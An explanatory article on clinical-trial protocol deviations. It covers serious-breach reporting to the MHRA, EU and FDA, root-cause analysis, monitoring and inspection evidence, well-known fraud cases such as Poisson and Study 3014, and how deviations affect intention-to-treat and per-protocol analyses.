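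Some sponsors forbid planned departures from the protocol. For example, *Progressive resistance and flexibility exercises versus usual care advice*, a trial for people with a broken wrist, allows no planned waivers.

The FDA's draft has no seven-day notice for drug trials. If the six bottles had been in Ohio, the investigator would have told the sponsor and the ethics committee, but the FDA might not have heard about the doses until the company applied to sell the tablet, perhaps years later. It would have heard sooner if a participant had suffered a serious, unexpected reaction that the sponsor suspected the tablets had caused, because American law requires the sponsor to report such reactions during the trial. Under section 3.12 of E6(R3), the sponsor should notify regulators or ethics committees of serious non-compliance "in accordance with applicable regulatory requirements", so the deadline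 still depends on local law.

### Finding the cause

The six participants are safe once they have new labels, but the sponsor still has to stop the error from happening again. Under E6(R3), if non-compliance has significantly affected participants or results, or could do so, the sponsor should normally perform a root-cause analysis, take corrective and preventive action, and confirm that the action is adequate. The FDA recommends a root-cause analysis when similar deviations recur, and lets either the sponsor or the investigator conduct it.

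In a root-cause analysis, investigators keep asking why something happened until they reach a cause that somebody can remove. The Leeds pharmacist typed the wrong instruction because he copied a sample label from the trial's pharmacy manual. The sample was wrong because the sponsor's staff had taken it from an earlier study, in which participants took the tablet twice a day. Nobody noticed the error because nobody compared the manual with the protocol before sending it out. If the sponsor had stopped at the first answer, it would have retrained one pharmacist and left the faulty manual at nineteen other hospitals.

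The sponsor reaches this conclusion on 16 September and asks the other hospitals to check their bottles. A pharmacist in Hamburg has put the same label on two bottles but has not yet handed them out. The sponsor must now decide whether to notify the EU as well. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Notification of serious or repeated non-compliance with good clinical practice*, a breach that occurred only outside the EU needs a notice only if it significantly affects participants in the EU or the reliability of the data. Nobody in Germany has taken a wrong dose, and six participants out of 600 are unlikely to change the result. But the European Medicines Agency describes a case in which incorrect instructions in a protocol led to harm, and it wants a report because participants at other sites could be equally at risk. The sponsor decides to notify through the EU portal on 17 September,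 within seven days of learning about the six participants.

The European agency's list of what to submit with a notice is a good guide to what regulators want to know about a breach. It includes:

- whether the trial supports an application to sell a medicine
- whether the same breach affects other trials
- how the sponsor assessed the extent of the damage
- the root cause
- each corrective or preventive action, with the person responsible, the timeline and whether it is complete
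- the actual consequences, as distinct from the potential ones.

On 2 October the sponsor sends both authorities its plan. The corrective actions are the new labels, extra potassium tests for the six participants and the removal of the two bottles in Hamburg. As preventive actions, the sponsor replaces the sample label in the manual and has a second employee check every future manual against the protocol. Its monitors will compare labels with the protocol at every hospital for three months to find out whether the plan has worked. The sponsor also searches its other trials for manuals with labels from the same earlier study.

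In the European agency's version of the case in which a whole cohort took triple doses, one participant had received a wrong dose some months earlier, and the sponsor had put corrective action in place. The agency calls the case a serious breach partly because the problem persisted despite that action.

When a hospital has many deviations, the FDA suggests first checking whether it needs more staff or training. If it keeps making important errors after attempts to help it, the sponsor should consider removing it from the trial. Staff who expect punishment have a reason to hide errors, and the MHRA warns sponsors not to use serious breach notices to punish hospitals or manage their performance.

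### What the regulator does with a notice

The MHRA's clinical practice team acknowledges the sponsor's form, gives the case a number and assigns it to an inspector. According to the MHRA, the inspector may then take one or more of these steps:

1. Log the notice and do nothing more, although inspectors may examine the case at a later inspection.
2. Ask for more information, further investigation or a better corrective plan.
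3. Inform other bodies, such as the ethics committee, the MHRA's licensing division or regulators abroad, or ask the sponsor to do so.
4. Start a triggered inspection, which is an inspection in response to a particular concern.
5. Refer the case to the MHRA team that considers suspending or ending a trial's authorisation.
6. Refer individuals to a professional body, such as the General Medical Council for doctors.
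7. Refer a critical case to the Inspection Action Group, from which it may go on to the enforcement unit. The possible results include an infringement notice and a criminal investigation.

The inspector closes the case once everyone has completed the necessary actions. In the Leeds case, an inspector would probably ask about the six participants and the manual, and might close the case after the October report. After a case closes, the MHRA can still take the serious breach into account when it assesses applications for new trials or for permission to sell a medicine.

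In the EU, the member states concerned assess a notice of a serious breach together. The Danish Medicines Agency first considers whether the breach is serious. If the authorities decide that it isn't, they ask the sponsor to withdraw the notice. If it is, the agency reviews the corrective plan and can demand additions. It can also require a change to the protocol, stop the trial temporarily or decide that an inspection is necessary. Sponsors generally have ten days to answer the agency's questions.

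The EU also publishes serious breaches and the authorities' assessment of them. According to Denmark's account of the rules, the public can see the sponsor's description of the breach and its corrective actions, but not the attached documents. If the description merely refers to an attachment, the Danish agency sends the sponsor a request for information, to keep sponsors from putting all the substance in attachments.

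### Patterns and quality tolerance limits

The Leeds error was serious enough to attract attention by itself, but many deviations become a problem only in large numbers. Under E6(R3), sponsors should therefore set acceptable ranges in advance, where relevant, for risks to the trial's critical features. A range that applies to the whole trial is called a quality tolerance limit. If the trial goes beyond this limit, the sponsor should evaluate whether there is a systemic problem and whether to act.

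E6(R3) gives no numbers, so suppose the blood-pressure company sets a limit of 5% on the share of participants without a valid reading at week twelve. If 15 of the first 240 participants to reach week twelve have no valid reading, the share is 6.25%. This is over the limit, so the company has to look for an explanation.

The company first counts the missing readings at each hospital. Two hospitals, with 24 of the 240 participants, account for nine of the 15 missing readings, a rate of 37.5%. The other eighteen hospitals are missing six readings from 216 participants, or 2.8%, so the problem is local. Perhaps both hospitals hold their blood-pressure clinic on one day a week, and participants who miss it have to wait too long for the next. If the missing readings had been spread evenly across all twenty hospitals, the company would have had more reason to suspect the protocol itself.

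The percentage means little at the start of a trial, when one missing reading among the first ten participants is 10%. A limit also doesn't measure how serious each event is. The six Leeds participants are 1% of the planned 600, so they would not exceed a 2% limit on wrong doses. The sponsor needs both systems, one for single events that could hurt someone and one for small failures that accumulate.

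If small deviations become so numerous that the sponsor reclassifies them as important, the FDA recommends that the sponsor tell the investigator. If the trial exceeds a quality tolerance limit, the sponsor should summarise important cases and its response in the final report.

### Where the records end up

The nurse's log entry is only the first record. The sponsor keeps the main documents about the trial in the trial master file, which inspectors can read. At a minimum, the MHRA expects this file to contain the decision on whether an event was a serious breach. If the sponsor reported the event, the file should also contain the report form and the correspondence with the inspector.

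When the company applies to sell the tablet in the United States, it sends the FDA the clinical study report, the full account of the trial's methods and results. The FDA says the main text should discuss the important deviations, and an appendix should list every participant who had one, by identification number and hospital. The company should also submit a dataset of all deviations in a standard format, with a field that shows whether it considered each one important. An FDA reviewer can then check whether the deviations significantly affected data quality. An application for a medical device should describe any departures the investigators made from the plan.

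The six double doses would appear in all three places, but a visit one day late would appear only in the dataset. In the EU, the study report should also include every serious breach, even one that was not a protocol deviation.

The MHRA also says that staff who choose hospitals and contractors for future trials should be able to see records of any serious breaches involving those organisations.

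### Does reporting everything bury what matters?

Under the FDA's draft, sponsors would receive information on all deviations and submit all of it in the dataset. Al-Faruque reports that PhRMA, which lobbies for the American drug industry, objected and wanted the FDA to replace "all" with "important" or "all important", as in the ICH guidance. PhRMA cited the FDA's 2012 guidance on safety reports, which it said had reduced the number of uninformative reports from sponsors. The concern is reasonable, since a reviewer who has to read about hundreds of late visits may overlook six double doses.

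But the comparison with safety reports applies to only part of the draft. Urgent safety reports reach the FDA during a trial, and someone has to read each one. The deviation dataset arrives with the application, and a reviewer can sort it by importance in seconds. The complete dataset also lets the FDA check the sponsor's judgement. If the company had classified the Leeds error as unimportant and sent only important deviations, the error would have been missing from the dataset and the FDA could not have found the misclassification there.

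The objection is stronger when applied to the work of collecting reports. The Association of Clinical Research Organizations told the FDA that most sponsors and CROs track deviations in management software that hospitals cannot enter reports into directly. If investigators had to make formal reports in a second system, staff would have to reconcile the two. AdvaMed, which represents device manufacturers, asked the FDA to accept "derived" deviations, saying that this would reduce duplicate data entry. For example, software that already has the date of every visit can identify late ones without a nurse filling in a form.

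The draft limits what people have to read immediately. Ethics committees should receive important deviations when investigators identify them, but other deviations can wait unless they present an apparent immediate hazard. The draft also excludes faults outside the protocol from the deviation process. E6(R3) takes a similar approach, in which monitors should tell investigators about relevant deviations but highlight the important ones and concentrate on fixing those.

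Both documents also recommend simpler protocols, so that there are fewer deviations to report. Under E6(R3), trials should avoid unnecessary complexity, procedures and data collection. The FDA's suggestions include flexible time frames, remote assessments and fewer nonessential activities. The blood-pressure company could allow seven days either side of a visit instead of three, let participants have some checks at home, and drop the week-eight weighing that no analysis uses. It could also permit a day or two of a prohibited drug if that would not affect safety or the results. PhRMA supported this part of the draft.

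Simplifying a protocol can also hide problems with the data. If a sponsor widens a visit window, fewer late visits count as deviations, even though participants arrive no earlier. This saves pointless paperwork without hiding a problem only if a reading taken a week late is as useful as one taken on time. The FDA's advice avoids this risk only if the sponsor first works out which parts of the protocol are critical, as the draft also recommends.

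### When a sponsor decides not to report

Sponsors decide whether a breach is serious, and they have commercial reasons to say no. The regulators' main safeguard is to make them write the decision down. Suppose a participant in Manchester took two tablets by mistake one morning in July, and the sponsor recorded the deviation but decided it was not a serious breach because the participant took only one extra tablet and was not harmed. This assessment stays in the trial master file, where an MHRA inspector may examine it. After the Leeds error, the sponsor should also reread the assessment and check the label on the Manchester bottle.

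In one of the MHRA's published cases, documents in a sponsor's trial master file indicated that a hospital might have committed fraud by reusing data from earlier time points for later ones. The sponsor investigated without notifying the MHRA and found an honest mistake rather than fraud, so there was no serious breach. But the MHRA noted that if the hospital had committed fraud that damaged the data, the sponsor would have missed the seven-day deadline for reporting it.

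In many trials a CRO assesses breaches for the sponsor, and the two may disagree. If the blood-pressure company's CRO considered the Leeds error serious and the company refused to report it, the European Medicines Agency would expect a record of both positions and the company's reasons. The company would still make the final decision, but an inspector could later read that the CRO had disagreed.

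If the Leeds investigator believes a serious breach has occurred and the sponsor does not report it, the UK's MHRA wants her to consider reporting it directly, leaving the trial, or both. She doesn't need the sponsor's permission. The MHRA also says that arguments over who is responsible for reporting should not delay a report.

All these safeguards depend on somebody noticing and recording the deviation. If the Leeds nurse had thrown the bottle away without counting the tablets, the sponsor would have had no decision to document, and the CRO and investigator would have had nothing to dispute.

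## How monitoring, audits and inspections find unreported deviations

Even if the Leeds nurse had thrown the bottle away and left the hospital's deviation log empty, the pharmacy would still have a copy of the wrong label, the laboratory would have the raised potassium results, and six participants would remember taking two tablets a day. Finding unreported deviations requires evidence like this, which exists apart from the hospital's own report. An outsider who has only what the hospital chose to send can check whether the report is complete and consistent, but not whether it is true.

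### Comparing the report with the source

When a participant comes for a visit, the nurse writes the blood-pressure reading in the medical notes and later enters it into the sponsor's database. The notes are a source record, meaning the place where the information was first written down. In source data verification, a monitor compares the database with the notes. If the notes give a participant's age as 77, the database says 74, and the trial's upper age limit falls between the two, the monitor has found an unreported enrolment over the limit. While at the site, the monitor may also read the consent forms and inspect the pharmacy.

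She can catch a false copy this way, but if the investigator also wrote 74 in the notes, the two records agree, and she needs a third record that he did not write, such as a letter from the participant's family doctor. She also needs to see the notes themselves, because whoever chooses which pages to copy can leave out the one that shows the deviation. EMA's *Annual Report of the Good Clinical Practice Inspectors Working Group 2024* (2025) lists cases in which monitors had no direct access to electronic health records, and others in which they checked data only against uncertified copies.

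Many sponsors have tried to check every figure against its source, which takes a lot of time. Checking a small sample instead is a good way to find systematic errors, but it can easily miss isolated ones. Suppose a hospital has enrolled 30 people in the blood-pressure trial, three of them over the age limit, and the monitor reads the notes of four people chosen at random. The chance that she picks none of the three is 27/30 × 26/29 × 25/28 × 24/27, or 64%. If the hospital had made the same mistake with all 30, she would find it in the first file.

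The most direct test of monitoring visits took place inside START, an international trial about when to begin HIV treatment. Wyman Engen, Huppler Hullsiek and colleagues (2020), in *A randomized evaluation of on-site monitoring nested in a multinational randomized trial*, report that 99 sites were chosen at random to receive a visit every year, while 97 received none. All 196 sites had central monitoring, and their own staff checked their work twice a year. The researchers counted the participants with at least one of these problems:

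- an error in eligibility
- a violation of the consent rules
- HIV treatment that the protocol did not recommend
- an important clinical event that the site reported more than six months late
- altered or fraudulent data.

After 469 visits, 134 of the 2,107 participants at the visited sites (6.4%) had a recorded problem, compared with 85 of 2,264 (3.8%) at the others. The odds of a recorded problem were 1.7 times as high with visits (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 2.7). Consent violations were the most common problem in both groups. The largest relative difference was in eligibility errors, where the odds were 12 times as high, but there were so few of these errors that the interval ran from 1.8 to 85. Nobody found fraud at either set of sites, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well visits uncover it.

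The visits probably didn't cause the extra violations. Sites were chosen for visits at random, so the unvisited sites should have had violations at about the same rate, and their staff and the central monitors missed some of them. If the true rate was 6.4% everywhere, about 59 more participants at the unvisited sites had a violation that nobody recorded. The number could be higher, since the visiting monitors may have missed some too.

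The visits cost over $2 million, or roughly $37,000 for each additional participant with a violation. Wyman Engen and colleagues concluded that the visits were of limited value to START, given the kind of problems found. Their conclusion is about one trial, whose sites already had two other layers of monitoring.

START also doesn't show whether visits improve a site's conduct, because the visited sites had both more help and more scrutiny. In a German study, *Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017), 213 sites in 11 academic trials received either extensive visits or monitoring adapted to the trial's risks. The extensive group had 2.1 times as many visits and 2.7 times as many hours on site. The study avoided START's problem by sending independent auditors to both groups after the trials to count participants with at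 least one major GCP problem. Risk-adapted monitoring was no worse than extensive monitoring, within the margin that the researchers had set beforehand.

### Looking for odd numbers from the office

In central monitoring, the sponsor's staff examine the trial's data without visiting the hospitals. If the Leeds hospital had entered the number of tablets each participant returned, a simple software check could have flagged the bottles with four left instead of 32. Other checks use statistics to compare hospitals. A statistician might look for a hospital where nobody reports side effects, or where blood pressure varies much less than elsewhere, because people who invent readings tend to keep them near a typical value. Visits dated on a public holiday are also worth asking about.

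Statisticians can also check last digits. A digital blood-pressure monitor should produce each last digit about 10% of the time. If a hospital has 30 participants with five visits each, about 15 of the 150 readings should end in zero, give or take four. If 60 do, chance is not a plausible explanation. The nurse may have invented the readings, or may have used an old dial instrument and rounded to the nearest ten. To find out what happened, somebody has to visit the hospital and look at the equipment and the notes.

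Comparing hospitals doesn't reveal an error that all of them share. If every pharmacist had copied the faulty label, Leeds would have looked normal. Comparison also doesn't reveal a single forged consent form, because the forgery doesn't change the numbers. But central monitors can examine all twenty hospitals every week, while a visiting monitor may not return to one for months.

Sponsors often combine the two methods by visiting the hospitals whose data look worrying. *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* (Stenning, Cragg and colleagues, 2018) reports TEMPER, a study that tested this in three British cancer trials with more than 100 sites each. The trial teams scored sites on "triggers", such as missing forms, slow answers to questions about data, many protocol deviations, or a general sense that something was wrong. Monitors visited each site the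 team picked and a paired low-scoring site of similar size and age, usually within four weeks.

The teams made 42 such pairs between 2013 and 2016. The researchers measured the share of visits that turned up at least one "major" or "critical" problem that central monitoring or an earlier visit had not already found. They had expected about 70% for the triggered sites and hoped for 40% or less for the others. The actual figures were 88% and 81%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

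The triggers had partly worked. About half of the findings concerned re-consent, in which participants agree again after information about a drug's risks changes. Many of these updates were minor, so an independent committee had recommended, before anyone saw the results, a second analysis without these findings. In that analysis the figures differed clearly, at 86% for triggered sites and 60% for the others. Critical findings were also about twice as common at triggered sites, though the numbers were small.

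The 81% matters more than the comparison for finding unreported deviations, because it means that about four in five sites that seemed to be in order had a serious finding unknown to the trial's headquarters. Across all the visits, including ten extra ones to sites with many participants, monitors found 25 major instances of an unreported serious adverse event or other notable event, and 12 of an unreported endpoint. Yet Stenning and colleagues saw no problem that would have threatened the results or participants' safety across a whole trial. Like regulators, they graded findings mainly by their importance for an individual participant.

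One weakness of the study was that the monitors knew which sites had set off triggers, although the committee that reviewed the grades did not. Another was that it tested the triggers the trials already used, so better triggers might predict problems more accurately. High recruitment, a common reason to visit a site, did not predict problems. Sites where the research nurse did more of the trial's tasks had fewer problems.

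Knott, Valdes-Marquez and colleagues (2015), in *Improving efficiency of on-site monitoring in multicentre clinical trials by targeting visits*, had more success with statistical checks. A senior monitor visited 12 sites with high statistical scores and nine with low scores that the national teams had identified as possible problems. The monitor found issues at 11 of the 12 high-scoring sites but only two of the nine others. The statistics were apparently a better guide than the national teams' suspicions, though most of the findings were minor signs of "sloppy practice" and the sample was only 21 sites.

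*New monitoring strategies for clinical trials*, a Cochrane systematic review of research up to March 2021, found only eight studies that compared ways of monitoring. Its firmest conclusion, based on moderate-certainty evidence, is that monitoring adapted to risk misses about as many major and critical problems as extensive visits do (ratio 1.03, confidence interval 0.81 to 1.33). When triggered visits were compared with regular ones, the combined ratio was 1.83 in favour of triggered visits, but the confidence interval ran from 0.51 to 6.55, so they could also be worse.

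All of these studies count the problems found. Cochrane also looked for effects on recruitment, retention and costs, but not on participants' health. A sponsor can therefore use this research to learn how to find more violations for less money, but not whether finding them prevented any harm.

### What auditors tell the sponsor, and what regulators don't ask for

A monitor may have worked with the same hospital for years, and may have overlooked a problem herself. An auditor, who has no part in running the trial, checks whether the whole system works, including the monitoring. He reads the monitors' reports, then goes through a few hospitals' records to see what the monitors missed. He can also audit the sponsor's departments and its contractors. An auditor at the blood-pressure company might have noticed that no procedure required anyone to compare the pharmacy manual with the protocol.

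The auditor reports to the sponsor. E6(R3) says regulators should not routinely request audit reports, to preserve the independence and value of auditing. If every audit report went to an inspector, sponsors would have a reason to commission fewer audits and to ask for mild wording. Regulators may still ask for a report in particular cases, for example when they have evidence of serious non-compliance.

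Under this arrangement, a company can know about a serious problem while its regulator does not. The seven-day rule reduces this risk in the EU and the UK because it applies however the sponsor learned of a serious breach. If an auditor finds one, the sponsor must report the breach even if it keeps the audit report to itself. American drug trials have no equivalent requirement.

A sponsor can also avoid finding deviations by auditing very little. In 2024, EMA's inspectors found some sponsors that had audited no investigator sites and others that had audited none of their own processes.

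### What inspectors find

Inspectors do much the same work as auditors, but they work for the regulator and have legal powers. Most inspections are routine. In the EU, EMA chooses trials and sites for its routine programme partly by risk factors and partly at random, according to EMA's *Key figures in 2025*, so no sponsor can be sure of avoiding one. A serious breach notice, a complaint or strange data in an application can lead to a for-cause, or triggered, inspection. Many inspections take place when a company applies to sell its product. By then the trial is often over, and inspectors can no longer protect its participants.

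The FDA runs its inspections through the Bioresearch Monitoring programme. FDA's *Bioresearch Monitoring (BIMO) Fiscal Year 2024 Metrics* covers 1,076 inspections that the agency finished classifying that year and sorts them by what should happen next. "Voluntary action" means inspectors found problems but the agency leaves the correction to the site or company, and "official action" means the problems justify regulatory action.

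| Who was inspected | Inspections | No action | Voluntary action | Official action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 609 | 484 | 110 | 15 (2.5%) |
| Sponsors and CROs | 99 | 83 | 15 | 1 (1.0%) |
| Sponsor-investigators | 10 | 4 | 3 | 3 (30%) |
| Ethics committees | 86 | 78 | 6 | 2 (2.3%) |

The row for sponsor-investigators, the doctors who sponsor their own trials, stands out. Ten inspections are too few to judge by, but the pattern holds over the five years from 2020 to 2024, when 12 of 52 such inspections (23%) ended in official action, against 43 of 2,775 (1.5%) for other investigators. The reason could be that nobody outside the doctor's own team monitors the work, or that the FDA inspects these doctors mainly when it already suspects something, but these figures can't show which.

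The FDA lists failure to follow the protocol among its most common observations at investigators' sites, together with poor records, late or missing safety reports and faults in consent, but it does not say how often it cites each one. The agency's final classification can also differ from the one the inspector recommended. Citeline's *US FDA's Bioresearch Monitoring Program Should Evaluate Hiring And Retention Strategies* reports that inspectors complained to the Government Accountability Office, which reviews federal agencies for Congress, that the FDA's drugs centre downgraded their recommended classifications. The 2.5% may therefore be lower than it would have been if the FDA had followed the inspectors' recommendations.

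The European figures count findings rather than inspections, and EMA does not say how many sites had a critical finding. Inspectors working at EMA's request visited 67 sites in 2024, 52 routinely and 15 for cause, and recorded 11 critical and 324 major findings, an average of five per site. Only 28 of the 335 findings (8%) were classed under protocol compliance, including 12 about safety reporting, compared with 35 about monitoring and 38 about source documents. The monitoring findings included monitors' failure to detect protocol deviations and missing laboratory values.

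The same number of inspections in 2023 produced 36 critical findings, according to a trade summary, *Annual Report of the GCP Inspectors' Working Group*. Inspectors choose different sites each time, so the difference isn't good evidence that trials improved that much in a year. The number of inspections rose by 26% in 2025.

European inspectors held sponsors solely responsible for 53% of the findings and investigators for 21%. In the United States, by contrast, all ten warning letters that the programme issued in 2025 went to investigators, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA BIMO inspection trends*. Part of the difference comes from whom inspectors visit, because a regulator that inspects mostly investigators will mostly find investigators' mistakes. More than a quarter of the European visits were to sponsors, and these produced about eight findings each, twice as many as visits to investigators.

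British statistics are older and less detailed. *MHRA's GCP Inspection Metrics* reports that in the year to March 2020, the agency inspected 11 sponsors, 5 CROs and 12 investigator sites in the UK, among others, and carried out two triggered inspections. But a single inspection can lead to a lot of work. After the MHRA inspected Nottingham University Hospitals in March 2024, the trust had to carry out 62 corrective and 68 preventive actions. NUH's *MHRA Regulatory Inspection* reports that all but one were complete, and that the last was due later in 2026.

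### NSABP B-06: two dates for one operation

Monitors, auditors and inspectors come from outside and have to reconstruct what happened, while a nurse who saw a doctor change a date already knows. Insiders can also explain why something happened, which is rarely clear from records. But they may be mistaken or fear for their jobs, and they usually need someone more powerful to act. In three well-known American cases, how long the public took to find out after the first person knew depended heavily on what those more powerful people did.

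The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project (NSABP) was a network of hospitals that ran cancer trials. Its trial B-06, which began in 1976, compared removing the whole breast with removing only the tumour, with or without radiotherapy. Roger Poisson, a surgeon at St. Luc Hospital in Montreal, enrolled about 16% of the women. He falsified the records of some ineligible women in his trials to make them appear eligible, for example by changing a date of surgery.

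Staff at the network's headquarters discovered this in June 1990, when they noticed two reports of one woman's operation that were identical except for the date. The US Office of Research Integrity, which investigates misconduct in federally funded research, later counted 115 instances of fabricated or falsified data in the network's trials, going back to 1977. Poisson had escaped detection for about 13 years, and staff caught him only because an unaltered version of a source record had survived.

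The network told the National Cancer Institute in early 1991. The Office of Research Integrity published its findings in 1993, and the government barred Poisson from federal research funding for eight years. But most doctors and patients learned of the case only in March 1994, from the *Chicago Tribune*. By then the network had known for almost four years and had not published a corrected analysis. It published one in 1995, and leaving out the St. Luc patients did not change the conclusion that women survived equally long after either operation.

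Poisson said in his defence that he had regarded the entry rules as guidelines and had wanted his patients to have the benefits of taking part. If he was sincere, he had decided privately which parts of the protocol were important, and nobody who relied on the trial knew.

### Study 3014: the monitor who was right

In 2001, the drug company Aventis wanted to sell telithromycin, an antibiotic, in the United States. The FDA was worried about side effects, particularly on the liver, and asked for a large safety study. Study 3014 enrolled about 24,000 people through more than 1,800 doctors in a few months. Anne Kirkman Campbell of Gadsden, Alabama, enrolled the most participants, about 400, and much of her data was invented.

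Ann Marie Cisneros, who worked for the CRO, visited Campbell's practice in February 2002. She later told Congress that she had seen many warning signs, including suspicious consent forms and an improbable number of participants for a small town. She raised her concerns with the CRO, and Aventis also learned of them. Aventis examined the data, did not conclude that there had been fraud, and submitted the study to the FDA that summer.

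FDA inspectors went to Gadsden in October 2002 as part of a routine check on the study's largest sites and found the fraud themselves, about eight months after Cisneros had. When a panel of outside experts met in January 2003 to advise the FDA on the drug, the agency still let them discuss Study 3014 without telling them about the problems, which were under criminal investigation. Campbell pleaded guilty to fraud later that year and went to prison for nearly five years.

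The FDA approved telithromycin in 2004, relying on reports from countries where the drug was already on sale instead of on Study 3014. In 2007, after reports of severe liver damage, the FDA withdrew two of the drug's three approved uses. That October it also sent the company a warning letter, accusing it of failing to monitor the study properly and to bring investigators into compliance.

On-site monitoring worked in this case. A trained monitor visited the right practice, recognised the problem and told her superiors. The delay came afterwards, from people who could act on her report but whose large study would lose value if she was right.

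### RECORD 4: missing source records

RECORD 4 compared the blood-thinning tablet rivaroxaban with enoxaparin injections in about 3,100 people after knee replacement. It was one of four similar trials that Bayer and Johnson & Johnson used in their 2008 application to the FDA. During its review, the agency found serious problems at about half of the hospitals it inspected. At one American site, staff had systematically thrown away medical records. At other sites, inspectors found faults in randomisation and signs of falsified data.

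It is less clear than in Study 3014 how much the companies knew before the inspectors arrived. The FDA decided that it could not rely on the trial, and it based its 2011 approval of rivaroxaban for people with hip or knee replacements on the other three trials.

The FDA did not have to prove that the RECORD 4 results were wrong. Once a site has destroyed its source records, nobody can show that its data are right, so the company that wants to use the data cannot rely on them. Without that rule, an investigator with something to hide would have a reason to destroy the records.

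### How many deviations does nobody find?

The inspectors in all three cases, or the staff who did their work for them, saw only part of each trial. Ten inspections in a study like 3014 would cover about half of one per cent of its sites. Regulators improve their chances of finding problems by going to the sites with the most participants or the strangest data, and EMA's inspectors have been testing ways to choose sites by analysing individual patients' data. But the share of problems at sites chosen this way is a poor guide to how common problems are at the rest. A site with no findings may also just have had a short inspection.

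Nobody knows how many deviations in clinical trials are never found, and the number reported doesn't reveal it. A hospital may report many deviations because it is careless or because it records them conscientiously, and it may report none because it is excellent or because it is hiding something. The experiments give better evidence, because START's visits and TEMPER's visits to untriggered sites revealed problems where earlier checks had found none. But the monitors could count only the problems they found, and the trials' organisers had volunteered for the scrutiny.

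## What deviations do to a trial's results, and how often papers omit them

When the blood-pressure trial ends, its statisticians have a list of the deviations somebody found, and they have to decide how to handle the participants on it. Six participants in Leeds took double doses, and others gave up the tablets after a few weeks. Their readings don't show what one tablet a day does, but leaving them all out can make a useless drug look effective.

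### Why statisticians keep the people who deviated

A trial assigns people at random so that, apart from chance, the two groups differ only in their treatment. If one group then does better, the treatment is the likely reason. Removing people who deviated from the protocol can spoil this comparison, because they often differ from the rest. They may be sicker, for example, or suffer more from side effects.

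An intention-to-treat analysis counts everyone in their assigned group, whatever they did later. A per-protocol analysis counts only the people who followed the protocol closely enough. According to Galuchie and colleagues, important deviations help determine who is left out, under rules that the statistical analysis plan sets beforehand.

An invented trial shows how much the choice can matter. It tests a drug meant to prevent deaths, with 1,000 people in each group, and the controls get no drug. In the treatment group, 100 of the sicker people never take the drug.

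| | People | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| Treatment group: took the drug | 900 | 63 | 7% |
| Treatment group: did not take it | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Whole treatment group | 1,000 | 83 | 8.3% |

The intention-to-treat analysis compares a death rate of 8.3% in the drug group with 10% in the control group, a benefit of 1.7 percentage points. Excluding the 100 people who were assigned to the drug but did not take it lowers the drug group's death rate to 7% and raises the calculated benefit to 3 points, although no more people survived.

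The exclusion is unfair because the control group should contain about 100 equally sick people, who are all still counted. Researchers can't identify them because they were never offered the drug. But if 20 of them died too, the other 900 controls had 80 deaths, or 8.9%. The fair comparison is therefore between a death rate of 7% among people who took the drug and 8.9% among those 900 controls, a benefit of 1.9 points. The other 1.1 points of the apparent benefit come from removing sick people from only one group.

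A per-protocol analysis would show the same 1.1-point reduction in deaths for a drug that did nothing. The 900 people who took it would die at the same rate as the 900 comparable controls, 8.9%, but the analysis would compare them with the whole control group, where the rate is 10%. The intention-to-treat analysis would correctly find 10% in both groups.

Intention-to-treat analysis also has a drawback. It measures the effect of assigning people to a treatment, which is smaller than the effect of taking it if many of them don't take it. In PORT-C, a trial of radiotherapy after lung-cancer surgery, 23.9% of patients refused the radiotherapy, and the trial found no significant benefit overall (P = 0.20). In a per-protocol analysis, 42.8% of those who had radiotherapy were alive and free of cancer after three years, against 30.6% of the others (P = 0.05). *Beyond the P Value*, a guide to interpreting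 cancer trials, gives this as an example of how poor adherence can hide a real effect. That may be right, but patients who refuse further treatment after an operation may also be frailer than those who accept it, in which case the per-protocol analysis overstates the benefit of radiotherapy, as it did for the invented drug.

Diluting the treatment effect is more dangerous in a non-inferiority trial, which aims to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. If half the participants in both groups stop taking their tablets, the groups will look more alike even if the new drug is worse. Statisticians therefore usually want to see both the intention-to-treat and per-protocol analyses, and worry if the results differ.

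Some sponsors use a run-in phase to screen out people who are likely to deviate from the protocol. For example, people might take placebo tablets for ten days, and only those who manage it go on to random assignment. The comparison stays fair because the selection happens before random assignment. But *Failure to report protocol violations in clinical trials* (Sweetman and Doig, 2011) points out that the trial may overestimate the treatment's benefit and underestimate its risks compared with a trial without a run-in.

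None of these methods repairs bad data. If a hospital invents its readings, an intention-to-treat analysis includes the invented readings along with the rest.

### Deciding in advance

A sponsor that chose between these analyses after seeing the results could pick the more favorable one. To address this, ICH's E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to its guideline on trial statistics, asks sponsors to state exactly which effect they want to estimate, called the estimand, before they choose a method of analysis. As part of this, sponsors list the intercurrent events they expect, which are events after treatment begins that change what a measurement means or make it impossible to take, such as stopping the treatment, taking another drug or dying.

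Suppose a participant in the blood-pressure trial starts taking a second blood-pressure drug in week six. E9(R1) describes five ways to handle this:

- **Treatment policy:** use her week-twelve reading anyway, much as an intention-to-treat analysis would.
- **Composite:** count her as a failure of the trial tablet, because she needed something else.
- **Hypothetical:** estimate what her week-twelve reading would have been without the second drug.
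- **While on treatment:** use her readings from before week six.
- **Principal stratum:** study only the kind of person who would not need a second drug in either group, which requires assumptions, since nobody can observe what a participant would have done in the other group.

These approaches suit different questions. A health service deciding whether to pay for the tablet may prefer the first, because its patients will also add other drugs. A pharmacologist may be more interested in the third. The sponsor can use different approaches for different events, but has to name and justify them in advance.

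The addendum warns that a per-protocol analysis may not compare similar people and may not correspond to any useful estimand. It also separates intercurrent events from protocol deviations, since something can be one without being the other. For example, the protocol may allow a patient to start a second drug on a doctor's advice, even though this may change how a measurement should be interpreted. A visit one day late is a protocol deviation but may have no effect on the interpretation.

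An analysis plan can also specify how deviations will be reported. The plan in *Evaluating the efficacy and safety of GKT137831 in adults*, for a diabetes trial, calls for reporting the number and percentage of participants in each group with important and other deviations, as a share of everyone in the intention-to-treat analysis. Readers can then see whether one group deviated more than the other, the problem that made the invented example misleading.

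### How many deviations does a trial have?

The best-known figures come from the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development. *Benchmarking Protocol Deviations and Their Variation by Major Disease Categories* (Getz, Smith and colleagues, 2022) covers 187 protocols from 20 drug companies and CROs. The companies approved these protocols between 2013 and 2018 and finished collecting the main data by the end of 2019. The table takes the make-up of the sample from Applied Clinical Trials' *Quantifying Protocol Deviation Experience by Clinical Phase* and the averages from CenterWatch's *No End in Sight for Trial Complexity, CSDD Report Reveals*.

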